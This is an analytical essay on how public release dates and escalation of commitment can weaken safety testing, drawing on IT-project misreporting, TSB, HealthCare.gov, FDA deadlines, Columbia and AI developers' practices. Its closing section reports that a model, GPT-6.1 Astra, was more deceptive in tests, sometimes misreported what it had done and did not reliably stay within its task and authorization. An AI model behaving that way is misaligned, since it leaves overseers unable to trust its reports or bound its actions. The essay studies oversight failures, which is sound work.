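One better way to tell the two accounts apart is to change what other people know. If the board sees the same test results as the executive, carrying on no longer hides anything, so persistence to protect a reputation should decline, while persistence from self-justification should continue. Staw's students had no careers at stake and no secrets to keep, so under the economists' account, they had little reason to persist, except perhaps habits from ordinary life.

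Paying managers for accurate private forecasts is another way to tell whether they persist only to protect their reputation or because they have justified the decision to themselves. A manager concerned only with reputation knows that the project is in trouble and will forecast accordingly, while one who has justified the decision to themselves will be too optimistic even in private. This comparison is more useful for safety testing because it shows whether an executive's belief has changed or only their public statements.

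### From investments to test results

An executive who has announced a release has a stake in how people interpret ambiguous test results. No experiment at an AI developer has tested whether this changes the interpretation, so applying findings about investment decisions to risk estimates is an inference. The closest evidence comes from staff appraisals, where managers tend to rate people more favourably if they were responsible for hiring them. Schultze (2012) lists the overrating of employees among the known forms of escalation, along with bankers sticking with bad loans. Like a risk assessment, an appraisal is a judgement about evidence and leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

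Suppose a company has announced that a model will launch in June. In May, its testers report that novices with access to the model completed 14 of 40 steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure, compared with 10 for novices without it. The difference might be due to chance, or the model might help enough that the launch should be delayed. An executive asks for the test to be run again. The request is sensible, but the executive might not have made it if both groups had completed 10 steps.

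Repeating a test only after a worrying result, and going ahead if the second result is clean, lets more dangerous models through. Suppose the test raises an alarm for 70 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones. If the company repeats the test after every alarm, it will stop a dangerous model only after two alarms in a row. If the two runs are independent, that happens 49 percent of the time, so the share of dangerous models that get through rises from 30 to 51 percent. This can happen without anyone misreporting a result, and the company can truthfully say that false alarms have fallen from 20 percent to 4. To get the benefit of a second test without favouring release, a company could decide beforehand to test every model twice and treat conflicting results as a reason for further study.

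Clearer evidence might make people less likely to stand by a commitment after bad news. Armstrong and colleagues thought participants might not escalate their commitment if they had the information to work out the right answer. Scores that testers set in advance leave less to interpretation, but they don't bind OpenAI's advisory panel, so an executive's hopes can still affect the discussion of a borderline case.

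Colleagues who made no commitment themselves may come to share the hopes of those who did. *Vicarious entrapment* reports three experiments in which a second person took over a failing programme. The second person invested more in it if they had imagined the first person's point of view or if the two people's interests were linked. Staff who own shares in an AI developer and have spent months preparing a launch may well be in a similar position.

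Executives know that releasing a dangerous model could embarrass them far more than a delay would, which works against the bias. An executive who reads a borderline result favourably may also have had good evidence that the model was safe before announcing the date, and it would be wrong to ignore that evidence just because it is convenient.

Depending on the announcement, the bias could also make an executive overstate the danger. An executive who has publicly warned that a model may be extremely dangerous, and paused work on it, would be embarrassed by a finding that it was harmless. OpenAI was in this position with Astra, and confirmed its warning a few weeks later. The confirmation isn't evidence of bias, since a correct warning would have led to the same finding.

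## Evidence from IT projects on how bad news is softened on its way up

In the escalation experiments, participants read the bad results directly. An executive who has announced a release date usually reads a summary, often based on another summary, and everyone who worked on it knew about the date. Since the late 1990s, researchers have studied how such reports go wrong in IT projects. These projects resemble AI releases in that nobody can judge the state of the work by looking at it, and the people who know most about the problems often work several levels below the person who made the promise.

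### What auditors remembered

Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed American IT auditors, expecting them to be franker than project managers because an auditor's career seldom depends on the success of a particular project. They mailed 2,231 questionnaires and got 579 back. Most questionnaires asked the auditor to describe a troubled project that kept receiving resources after the auditor thought it should have been stopped or redirected. The rest, assigned at random, asked about a completed project that had gone smoothly enough that the auditor never thought it should be stopped or redirected.

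The researchers estimated how common escalation was from the 361 respondents who had at least three years' experience and had worked on at least five projects. On average, these auditors said that 1.92 of their last five projects, or 38 percent, had escalated. They put the share over their whole careers at 30 percent. Once a project began to escalate, it continued for an average of 21 months before someone ended or redirected it.

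| | Escalated projects | Smooth projects |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and successful | 23% | 84% |
| Abandoned before completion | 18% | 4% |
| Average budget overrun, among projects that had one | 156% | 18% |
| Average schedule overrun, among projects that had one | 133% | 22% |

The table makes escalation look more harmful than the survey can show. The researchers asked the comparison group for completed projects that went well, so it's no surprise that most succeeded. Auditors looking for an example of escalation may also have picked the worst one they remembered. The 38 percent figure doesn't have this problem, but it could be too high if companies mainly send auditors to projects in trouble, or too low if companies that employ such auditors manage their projects better than other companies do.

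The auditors surveyed also answered questions about how the main decision maker had behaved, and the researchers tested which theory of escalation best distinguished escalated projects from the others. The best predictor was the completion effect, the pull of a goal that seems close. Auditors reported whether the decision maker had felt that the project had come too far to quit, and whether they had felt it was so near the end that it should continue. When both attitudes were present, the odds that a project had escalated were about 21 times as high as when neither was, allowing for project size (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 54). The odds were about seven times as high when the decision maker had hidden, distorted or put a positive spin on bad news for top management, and about four times as high when the sunk-cost effect was present. The need to justify a decision to oneself made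 no detectable difference.

The researchers tested the model based on the completion effect on projects they had kept out of the original analysis. It correctly classified 72 percent of the escalated projects and 81 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy of 75 percent is less impressive, because about 73 percent of all the projects had escalated. Calling every project escalated would have been nearly as accurate overall, but would have misclassified every project that had not escalated.

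This doesn't rule out self-justification, because an auditor can hear an executive say "we're nearly there" in a meeting but can't observe a private need to have been right. Keil, Mann and Rai warned against reading their results as proof that one theory is better than another.

The completion effect may also depend on misreporting. Software teams are known for progress estimates that rise steadily to 90 percent and then barely move, sometimes for half the project's duration. An executive who refuses to stop a project reported as 90 percent complete may be making a reasonable decision based on a false estimate.

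### From the engineer to the board

Researchers call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. They call it the deaf effect when the news reaches someone who could act on it but that person ignores or heavily discounts it. Either effect can cause a project to escalate, so this can happen without the person in charge knowing that anything is wrong.

Suppose an engineer works out that testing will finish eight weeks after the announced date. The team leader thinks a faster test setup could win back some time and reports a delay of six weeks. The programme manager plans to bring in a contractor and reports four and a half. The executive responsible for the release expects the team to find more time, as it usually does, and tells the board that the date may slip by about three weeks. Each of these three cut the delay by roughly a quarter and could defend the change. But the team leader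 may already have been counting on the contractor, in which case the board's figure includes the same saving twice.

Nobody in this example was afraid to report bad news, but in practice many people are, since reporting a delay can damage a manager's reputation just as abandoning a project can. Even a competent manager risks being blamed, because an executive often can't tell bad luck from poor work.

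Experiments have linked people's willingness to report bad news to factors including the organisation's climate, the urgency of the situation and the chance to shift blame. A 2013 survey by Smith, Thompson and Iacovou found that people with higher career ambitions were more likely to misreport a project's status. Some employees misreport because they are optimistic about a young project, although executives tend to blame dishonesty, according to Carrier Management (2014), which summarised advice from several researchers. The researchers advised executives to ask people at different levels instead of relying on one status report. In the example above, a single conversation with the engineer would have revealed the missing five weeks.

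### How often the reports are wrong

The best-known estimate of how often managers soften bad news comes from *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007), which is based on a simulation model, the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) later summarized the work as suggesting that managers bias 60 percent of status reports on high-risk IT projects and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so 40 percent of reports are too optimistic and 20 percent too pessimistic.

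These figures allow a rough calculation of how reliable a "green" status is. Suppose that 38 of 100 risky projects are in trouble, the share from the auditors' survey, and that a biased report always shows the wrong colour. Managers would then report 15 of the 38 troubled projects as green, along with 50 of the 62 healthy ones. About 23 percent of the green reports would come from projects in trouble, so a green report would still lower the board's estimate of the chance of trouble from 38 percent to 23 percent. In practice, many biased reports misstate a project's condition without changing the colour, so this calculation probably overstates the effect of bias. The 60 percent figure is also a model's output, not the result of comparing a large set of real reports with the actual condition of the projects.

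Keil, Smith and colleagues came closer to doing that. They studied nine IT projects in one US state, where a government oversight board could cut off a project's money. They held 118 interviews with 95 people, including programmers, managers, users, contractors and the board's own auditors. When they chose the projects, the board rated eight green and one yellow. The researchers found some misreporting in eight of the nine.

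Managers rarely had to lie outright to soften bad news. On one project, they answered exactly what the auditors asked and volunteered nothing, which they called "self-censoring". Another team met its deadlines by leaving functions out of each release and didn't mention this in its reports. A third moved unfinished work into a "phase 2" and a "phase 3", where the auditors wouldn't look. On a fourth project, managers reported that they were behind but not why, and the agency had paid out half the vendor's budget by the time it had received a tenth of the functions.

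Keil, Smith and colleagues concluded that auditors' scrutiny, which was supposed to prevent misreporting, sometimes made it worse. Project teams that thought the auditors were unfair became more guarded. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and asked for more information, which made the teams even more guarded. One manager described being questioned in an open meeting as "public humiliation". In the only project without misreporting, the staff had met with the auditors and agreed on what the reports should contain.

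Other projects in the same study fit this explanation less well. The team that invented later phases faced little scrutiny, so scrutiny can't have been the reason. On the project with the half-spent budget, the auditors threatened an external audit at the agency's expense. The managers then improved their reports, and the auditors eventually eased off. The agreement on the honest project is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the managers there were also angry with the auditors for insisting on attending their monthly meetings.

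Large projects may be especially prone to misreporting. *Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009) surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on government systems and found that people were more likely to bias their reports when a project was large, important and poorly controlled. An AI developer's next main model is large and important to the company, but how well the work is controlled varies.

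### Warnings that arrive and change nothing

Auditors interviewed by Mark Keil and Daniel Robey around 2000 said that managers had ignored their warnings about failing projects, a response known as the deaf effect. Some auditors had lost their jobs. Later researchers ran experiments on what makes a decision maker listen. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006) found that the messenger's credibility and gender affected how relevant participants judged a warning to be.

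*Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments that varied whether a warning came from a partner or an opponent of the project. People who heard the warning from a partner thought it more relevant, saw a higher risk and were less willing to continue the project. This difference shrank when the researchers described the choice in terms of losses, and grew when participants felt they had the project under control.

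*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* describes a similar experiment with 93 accounting students in Belgium, 78 of whom gave usable answers. They imagined that they owned an IT project at an insurance company and that an auditor, Mr Johnson, advised them to redirect it. Some read that top management strongly supported the auditors, and others read that it didn't. Support made no significant difference overall, though it seemed to help when Mr Johnson was an opponent and may have hurt when he was a partner.

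These experiments probably make the relationship look more important than it is. The students given Mr Johnson as an opponent read that he had a history of embarrassing project owners and was "NOT TO BE TRUSTED", so discounting his advice hardly counts as deafness. Still, a safety team that regularly delays releases could easily get a similar reputation inside an AI developer, whether or not its warnings are right.

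### TSB's migration

TSB is a British bank that split from Lloyds in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB a year later and planned to move it to a new platform built by Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined TSB. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), which explained the fine, TSB could have stayed on Lloyds' systems until July 2024. TSB aimed to move by the end of 2017, and the public knew this. Throughout the project, TSB maintained that it would not migrate until it was ready.

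The regulators criticised TSB for planning from "right to left". Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* explains this as starting from a target date and working backwards. Someone who plans from left to right works out how long each stage should realistically take and accepts the resulting date. The hypothetical model needed 20 weeks of testing but had a public date 12 weeks away. A left-to-right plan would show a late release, while a right-to-left plan would show 12 weeks of testing and no delay.

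On 20 September 2017 TSB accepted that its plan no longer worked and decided to draw up a new one. Nine days later, before the new plan was finished, it announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018. The new plan soon fell behind too. TSB had meant to run most types of testing one after another, but it ran some at the same time and changed the scope of others. It postponed some banking functions until after the move, much as the state project did with its phases 2 and 3. Testing ended the day before the decision to go ahead. TSB moved most of its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, three weeks after the announced quarter ended.

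The FCA describes several warning signs along the way, but in its summary it often writes only that "TSB" knew about a problem, without identifying who knew.

| Warning sign | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The project was already several months behind in March 2016 | TSB | Adopted a plan that still aimed for the end of 2017 |
| Reviews from April to November 2017 found weaknesses in how the bank would handle IT incidents | TSB's internal reviewers | The bank considered the issue low-impact and closed the resulting actions before the migration |
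| The first services on the new platform had problems | TSB | Did not reassess whether SABIS could deliver the rest |
| Around the end of February 2018, staff cut a test of the data centres | The people who made the decision, outside the proper committee | Considered only the risk that the test would disrupt live services; nobody reported the risk of skipping it |
| Letters from SABIS and its suppliers about their readiness listed unfinished tasks and tests | TSB | Kept talking to the suppliers, but asked SABIS for no updated confirmation before the board received an assurance on this point |

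The letters are a good example of bad news being softened on its way up. The FCA describes them as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". A supplier wrote, in effect, that it expected to be ready once it had finished certain tests. People who had no updated letter to rely on then gave the board a formal assurance of readiness.

The most expensive omission was probably the test of the data centres. The FCA thinks it would likely have revealed a configuration fault that kept customers out of online and mobile banking after the move. Many phoned or went to a branch instead, where other IT faults were already causing delays. The bank could not go back to the Lloyds platform and did not return to normal until 10 December. It received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The PRA, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks, noted that TSB was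 the first major UK bank to attempt a migration of this scale and complexity, and that it moved its customers mostly in one step. The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, according to the Bank of England.

TSB's board asked the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate the bank's 2018 IT migration. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* quotes the firm's conclusion that the system was "neither stable nor complete". The lawyers found that the board had asked pertinent questions but had not put certain "common sense challenges" to the executives. Williams (2019), in *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*, reported that the bank's technology chief had not alerted management to problems after an "ill-judged" assessment.

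The board disagreed with parts of the review. In its reply, TSB (2019) maintained that the evidence the directors had relied on had indicated readiness. This evidence included nine successful rehearsals and earlier moves, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers.

The lawyers and the board may both be right. Directors can carefully review everything they are given and still make a bad decision if nobody has told them about a cancelled test. That would make TSB mainly a case of the mum effect, although the directors also never seriously asked why the first plan had failed, which is closer to the deaf effect. It is harder to establish how much the date contributed. The direct causes were faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and more time would have helped only if TSB had used it for the right tests. The bank had already postponed the migration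 once, so a public date didn't make delay impossible.

### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the US government's website for buying health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The government had announced well in advance that the site would open on 1 October 2013. It crashed within two hours of opening.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) investigated how the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services had managed the HealthCare.gov project. Its staff report that they interviewed 86 current and former officials, staff and contractors and read thousands of documents, covering 2010 to 2015. HHS OIG's *HealthCare.gov* (2016) blames the agency's structure and culture, among other things. Policy and technology staff coordinated poorly, staff resisted passing on bad news or listening to it, and managers were reluctant to change plans when problems appeared. It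 concludes that the agency continued on a failing path.

In two of the projects, somebody senior knew about the trouble, but the people who could have fixed it didn't hear what reviewers had found. Kathleen Sebelius, then the health secretary, had hired a consultant to review the HealthCare.gov project and recommend better ways to manage it. According to Word & Brown's *HHS Failed To Heed Many Warnings That HealthCare.gov Was In Trouble*, nobody shared the consultant's advice with the technical staff who were building the site. In one of the state projects, the oversight board sent an agency executive letters demanding attention, and the executive never told the project team about them.

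The mum effect, as usually defined, covers only news going up, so it leaves out failures to pass concerns down. A company could have an excellent channel for staff to warn the board and still fail if the board's concerns never reach the testers. For instance, if a developer's leaders commission an outside review of a model, the review is of little use unless the people who run the tests can read it.

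HealthCare.gov and TSB are well documented because they failed. Investigators rarely interview 86 people about a website that opened on time and worked, or about a launch that managers quietly postponed after a warning. Successful projects may have had just as many worried engineers. TSB and its parent shared more than 2.8 million documents with Slaughter and May, and anyone who already knows what broke can probably find someone in them who predicted it. The two cases therefore show how warnings can get lost before a public date, but not how often this happens or how much more often it happens when the date is public. The auditors' survey covers many more projects, but it relies on auditors' memories of projects that had sometimes ended years earlier. Only one auditor described each project, judging both the managers' behaviour and the result. An auditor who knows that a project collapsed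 may well remember its managers as more evasive than they were.

### What staff at AI developers have said

There are no comparable investigations of AI developers, only accounts from staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared executives would put profits before safety.

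An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

If the accounts are accurate, staff at these companies talk fairly openly about the dangers, at least among themselves, and some of their leaders do so in public. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". This doesn't much resemble TSB, where the board apparently believed everything was ready. The complaint that executives are out of touch sounds more like the deaf effect, but it could also come from people who made their case, got a fair hearing and lost the argument. Readers can't tell which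 it was, because the article doesn't trace a particular warning from the person who raised it to the person who dismissed it.

The sources also aren't a random sample. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones, and two dozen people are a small share of two companies with thousands of staff. But employees who speak to the press can lose their jobs, so others with the same concerns may have kept quiet. The article shows substantial disagreement inside both companies, but it can't establish how many people are on each side or whether anyone changed a test result because of a release date.

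David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and criticised the company under his own name, calling its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

His view deserves more weight than an average employee's, because people can soften test results when they turn them into a report. But a broken culture could mean many things, including overwork or poor management, and his remark doesn't identify a finding that someone toned down. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle this either. Its pause of work on Astra in August supports the claim that it sometimes slows down, and shows that at least one piece of very unwelcome news reached people who acted on it. A company can act on a danger as conspicuous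 as Astra's hacking ability while smaller warnings, such as a skipped test or a caveat that someone deleted from a summary, never reach decision-makers.

An investigator with access to an AI developer's internal records could check whether bad news was softened on its way up by comparing the testers' original notes, each later summary and the final version that the leadership read before approving a release. At TSB, the regulators were able to compare the suppliers' letters with the assurance that the board received. To avoid studying only failures, the investigator would have to choose at random from all releases, including ones that went well and ones that the company delayed.

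## What a fixed release date does to safety testing

A fixed release date limits how long testers have to look for problems, so their reports may miss some even if they reach the leadership unaltered. Without a date, someone normally has to show that a model is safe enough before the company releases it, but once a date is set, the release tends to go ahead unless someone shows that the model is unsafe.

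### What "no problem found" means

Suppose one in ten new models has a serious fault, and testing finds such a fault at a rate of 0.3 a week. If a model has a fault, the chance that testing still hasn't found it after t weeks is e^(−0.3t), which is 74 percent after one week and 9 percent after eight.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault. In eight weeks, testers catch about 91 of these and miss 9. The 900 sound models also test clean, so 9 of the 909 clean results, or 1 percent, belong to faulty models. After one week, testers have missed 74 of the 100, so faulty models account for 74 of the 974 clean results, or 7.6 percent.

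| Weeks of testing | Chance of missing a fault that is there | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Share of all models in which testers find a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 74% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 55% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 30% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| 8 | 9% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 3% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

Testers can truthfully write "no problem found" after one week of testing or after eight, but the model tested for one week is more than seven times as likely to have the fault. An executive who reads only those words can't tell how long the model was tested.

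The burden of proof matters just as much. Suppose the company will accept a 2 percent chance of a fault. If the testers have to show that the model meets this standard, they need almost six weeks of testing without finding a fault, and the company cannot release an untested model. If the release goes ahead unless they find a fault, an untested model is released on time with a 10 percent chance of a fault. Under this second rule, cutting testing makes an on-time release more likely, because one week of testing stops 2.6 percent of models and eight weeks stop 9.1 percent.

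Testing is also vulnerable to delays because it comes near the end. If a company has planned eight weeks of testing and training finishes six weeks late, a fixed date leaves only two. The chance that a fault remains despite a clean result rises from 1.0 to 5.7 percent, although nobody decided to take more risk. Testers may also find a fault too late to repair it before the date, and then somebody has to decide whether it really counts as serious.

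The example is too simple in some respects. Testers usually find the easy faults first, so they find faults more slowly as they go on. Some faults may be beyond any test the company has. If one in five are, the chance that a fault remains never falls below about 2.2 percent. Extra weeks also become less useful. Going from one week of testing to four removes far more risk than going from eight to twelve, so a fixed date can be a reasonable way to keep testing from going on forever.

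### Deadlines for drug reviews

The best evidence from outside AI on how deadlines affect safety comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying fees to the FDA for its reviews, and the agency had to finish nine out of ten on time. It had six months to review "priority" drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments, and twelve months (later ten) to review the others. If it missed these targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

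*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines applied, a priority drug still under review in month six was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one still under review in month four. By month eight, after the deadline, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, there was no such peak in month six. For other drugs, the peak came in month twelve and moved to month ten when the deadline did. It's hard to see what other than the deadline could have caused that.

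They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval, comparing those the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. The comparison allowed for the disease, the company's experience, the year and the novelty of the treatment. The ranges in the table are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | Approximate 95% range |
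|---|---|---|
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label | 3.27 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stops selling a form of the drug | 1.54 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved just before a deadline also had more safety alerts. The result for discontinued forms could be due to chance, and the range for withdrawals is so wide that the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

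A deadline might lead to safety problems even if no one approves a bad drug. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they had to rush to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the agency consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had deadlines, although there was weaker evidence that this happened especially with last-minute approvals. In that case, approving the drug may have been right, but doctors got poorer warnings about how to use it. The equivalent at an AI developer would be making a sound decision to release a model but designing its safeguards in a hurry.

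Another possibility is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so are approved close to the deadline more often than easy ones. These difficult drugs would have had more safety problems whenever the FDA approved them. Carpenter's team tried to address this by matching drugs on observable characteristics and by comparing last-minute approvals with approvals at the same stage of review before 1992. Both checks supported their result, but neither can account for difficulties that reviewers noticed but that aren't recorded in the data.

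FDA officials, including Clark Nardinelli, had already disputed a 2008 article by Carpenter and two other colleagues. Nardinelli later joined Schick and Lanthier in a reply to the 2012 study, *Time Enough for Safety*. They objected that the study left out obvious confounding factors and contained several clear data errors. When they corrected the data and added plausible factors, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

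FDA officials have a reason to defend the agency's record, but they may still be right about the data errors. Withdrawals are rare, so reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the result a lot. A link that is no longer statistically significant could still be real, since a few hundred drugs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The studies provide strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but much weaker evidence that they made the approvals less safe.

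The deadlines also helped many patients get useful drugs sooner. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Deciding on less evidence carries some risk, with or without a deadline. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) notes that drugs approved through the FDA's faster pathways lead to later safety actions more often than drugs approved the standard way. But those pathways are for serious diseases, where patients may sensibly accept more risk.

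An AI developer's public release date may harm safety more than the FDA's deadlines did. The FDA promised only to decide by a certain month, so it could meet the deadline by rejecting a drug. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a rejection often just returned the work to the company. A developer that announces an October release has promised to approve the model, and its safety staff can't reject it without breaking that promise.

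### The countdown before the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of foam insulation had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines why NASA had kept flying after earlier foam strikes, and whether a date more than a year away influenced that decision.

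Another shuttle was due to carry a module called Node 2 to the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, which would complete the core of the American part of the station. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA risked losing White House and congressional support for it if it missed the date. The Board's report described the pressure as "driven by an artificial requirement" to deliver the module by a certain day. But the date had been realistic when NASA approved it in 2001, and managers had assumed they could postpone it if necessary.

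By late summer 2002, accumulated delays meant that NASA needed ten flights in less than 16 months. In their monthly briefings to NASA's head, programme managers typically devoted more than half their slides to the days left in the schedule. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. To recover lost days, managers cut back some tests at the Kennedy Space Center, ran more tasks in parallel and planned work over the holidays.

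On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam about the size of a small shoebox came off the shuttle Atlantis's tank during launch and damaged one of the booster rockets. NASA normally recorded such a loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which meant that before the next launch, someone had to solve the problem or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or its crew. NASA had used that label for every earlier loss it knew of from that part of the tank, and the group that studied the launch photographs recommended using it again.

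A committee chaired by the shuttle programme manager instead assigned the tank team an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. The team's answer was due on 5 December, although the next launch was planned for 10 November. The due date later slipped past Columbia's planned return, so NASA flew two more missions before it had an explanation.

Because the foam problem was given the milder label of "action" rather than "anomaly", those who wanted to launch could do so while others looked into it, without first having to show that the foam was harmless. NASA's rules required discussion only of unresolved anomalies, so the label also kept the foam off the agenda before Columbia's flight. The Board thought that discussing the foam might have made managers take the strike on Columbia more seriously.

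The foam did come up at the review before the November flight, but the case for flying was weak. NASA's safety office put the chance of losing no foam from that area at 99 percent. It had left out several earlier losses and averaged in the other side of the tank, where nobody had seen foam come off. The Board counted seven losses, including two that NASA had missed, in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten. Linda Ham, a senior shuttle manager, attended that review and raised no objection. During Columbia's flight, she wrote in an email that the reasoning "was lousy then and still is". Most of her questions about the new strike concerned what it meant for the next launch.

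The Board concluded that the date "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including the one about the October strike. But NASA had been growing used to foam for two decades and had called it an "accepted risk" in 1992, long before anyone scheduled Node 2. NASA also had another reason not to postpone the November flight, which was bringing home a space station crew that would otherwise exceed its agreed limit of 180 days in orbit. Columbia wasn't going to the station. The main evidence for the schedule's influence is the timing, because NASA broke with its usual label just when it had no spare days left.

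People at NASA disagreed about whether there had been schedule pressure before the Columbia accident. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, said that every manager denied it and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The Board sided with the workers. The workers spoke after seven people had died, so they may have remembered the pressure as greater than it was. But the managers could have sincerely denied the pressure and still been affected by it. One worker suspected that it worked subconsciously, saying that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does".

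Three years after the accident, NASA had reformed how it separated engineering judgments from the schedule, but the problem persisted. According to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*, NASA wanted to finish the station by 2010 and delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before completing the tests of whether it was safe to fly.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

By April 2025, OpenAI faced reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its main 2023 model. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparing for severe risks, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI was updating its models more often without fully retraining them, and it wanted automated tests that could keep up, alongside deeper reviews.

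Automation could make up for lost testing time. If it doubled the rate at which testers find faults in the example above, from 0.3 to 0.6 a week, four weeks of testing would give as much assurance as eight did before. To get the same assurance from one week, testers would have to find faults eight times as fast. Automated tests can probably achieve that for faults people already know how to look for, but they may do little to find unfamiliar ones, which can be the most dangerous in a new model.

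Therefore, neither the number of weeks spent on testing nor Heidecke's assurance settles whether the reviews got worse. Knowing how quickly the tests find faults would help. A developer could estimate this by planting known faults in a model, without telling the testers what they are, and recording how long the testers take to find them. It could then publish the detection rate with the length of the tests, so that readers could distinguish a quick review from a superficial one.

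The 2025 revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not rise. This may be justified, but it means a competitor's release can affect how much OpenAI has to prove about its own models.

### Goals that put a date on ability

OpenAI says it met the first of its two dated research goals, the intern, on time. The second, an automated AI researcher, isn't due until March 2028.

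Staff trying to meet a capability goal on time would like to find a model capable, whereas a release date tempts them to find it harmless. Both judgments can concern the same ability. OpenAI's framework tracks AI self-improvement as a possible source of severe harm, according to The Decoder. A model that does AI research could contribute to self-improvement. A company might be tempted to count an impressive result towards the goal while treating it as inconclusive for the safety threshold.

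Outsiders could also find it useful to compare a developer's judgment of whether it has met its public goal with its judgment of whether the model has crossed a safety threshold. If a developer announces that its model does research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, it will have trouble arguing in the system card that the model adds little to AI research. The comparison only works if the goal and the threshold rely on the same or similar tests.

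An organization that can't change a date may still be able to change the definition of what is due by then. NASA could choose how to classify the foam, and OpenAI could choose what to count as an intern. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose its definition to avoid missing the date, but publishing a test and a pass mark in October 2025 would have removed that suspicion. OpenAI still has time to publish them for its 2028 date.

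### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest counter-example to the worry about release dates also comes from OpenAI, which dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September 2026, and OpenAI confirmed it. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to handle harder tasks with less human help and to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It was to follow GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September after rating it "Critical" in cybersecurity.

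In tests, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its task and authorization, or for how it reported its work to users. OpenAI decided to work on making its next models safer instead of releasing this one.

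Jain's explanation puts the burden of proof on the model's supporters. She claimed only that the model had fallen short of a standard, not that it would cause a disaster. The company also gave up a product that was better in some ways shortly before its developer conference in San Francisco, an obvious place to show it. This case is evidence against the view that a planned release always overrides a bad test result.

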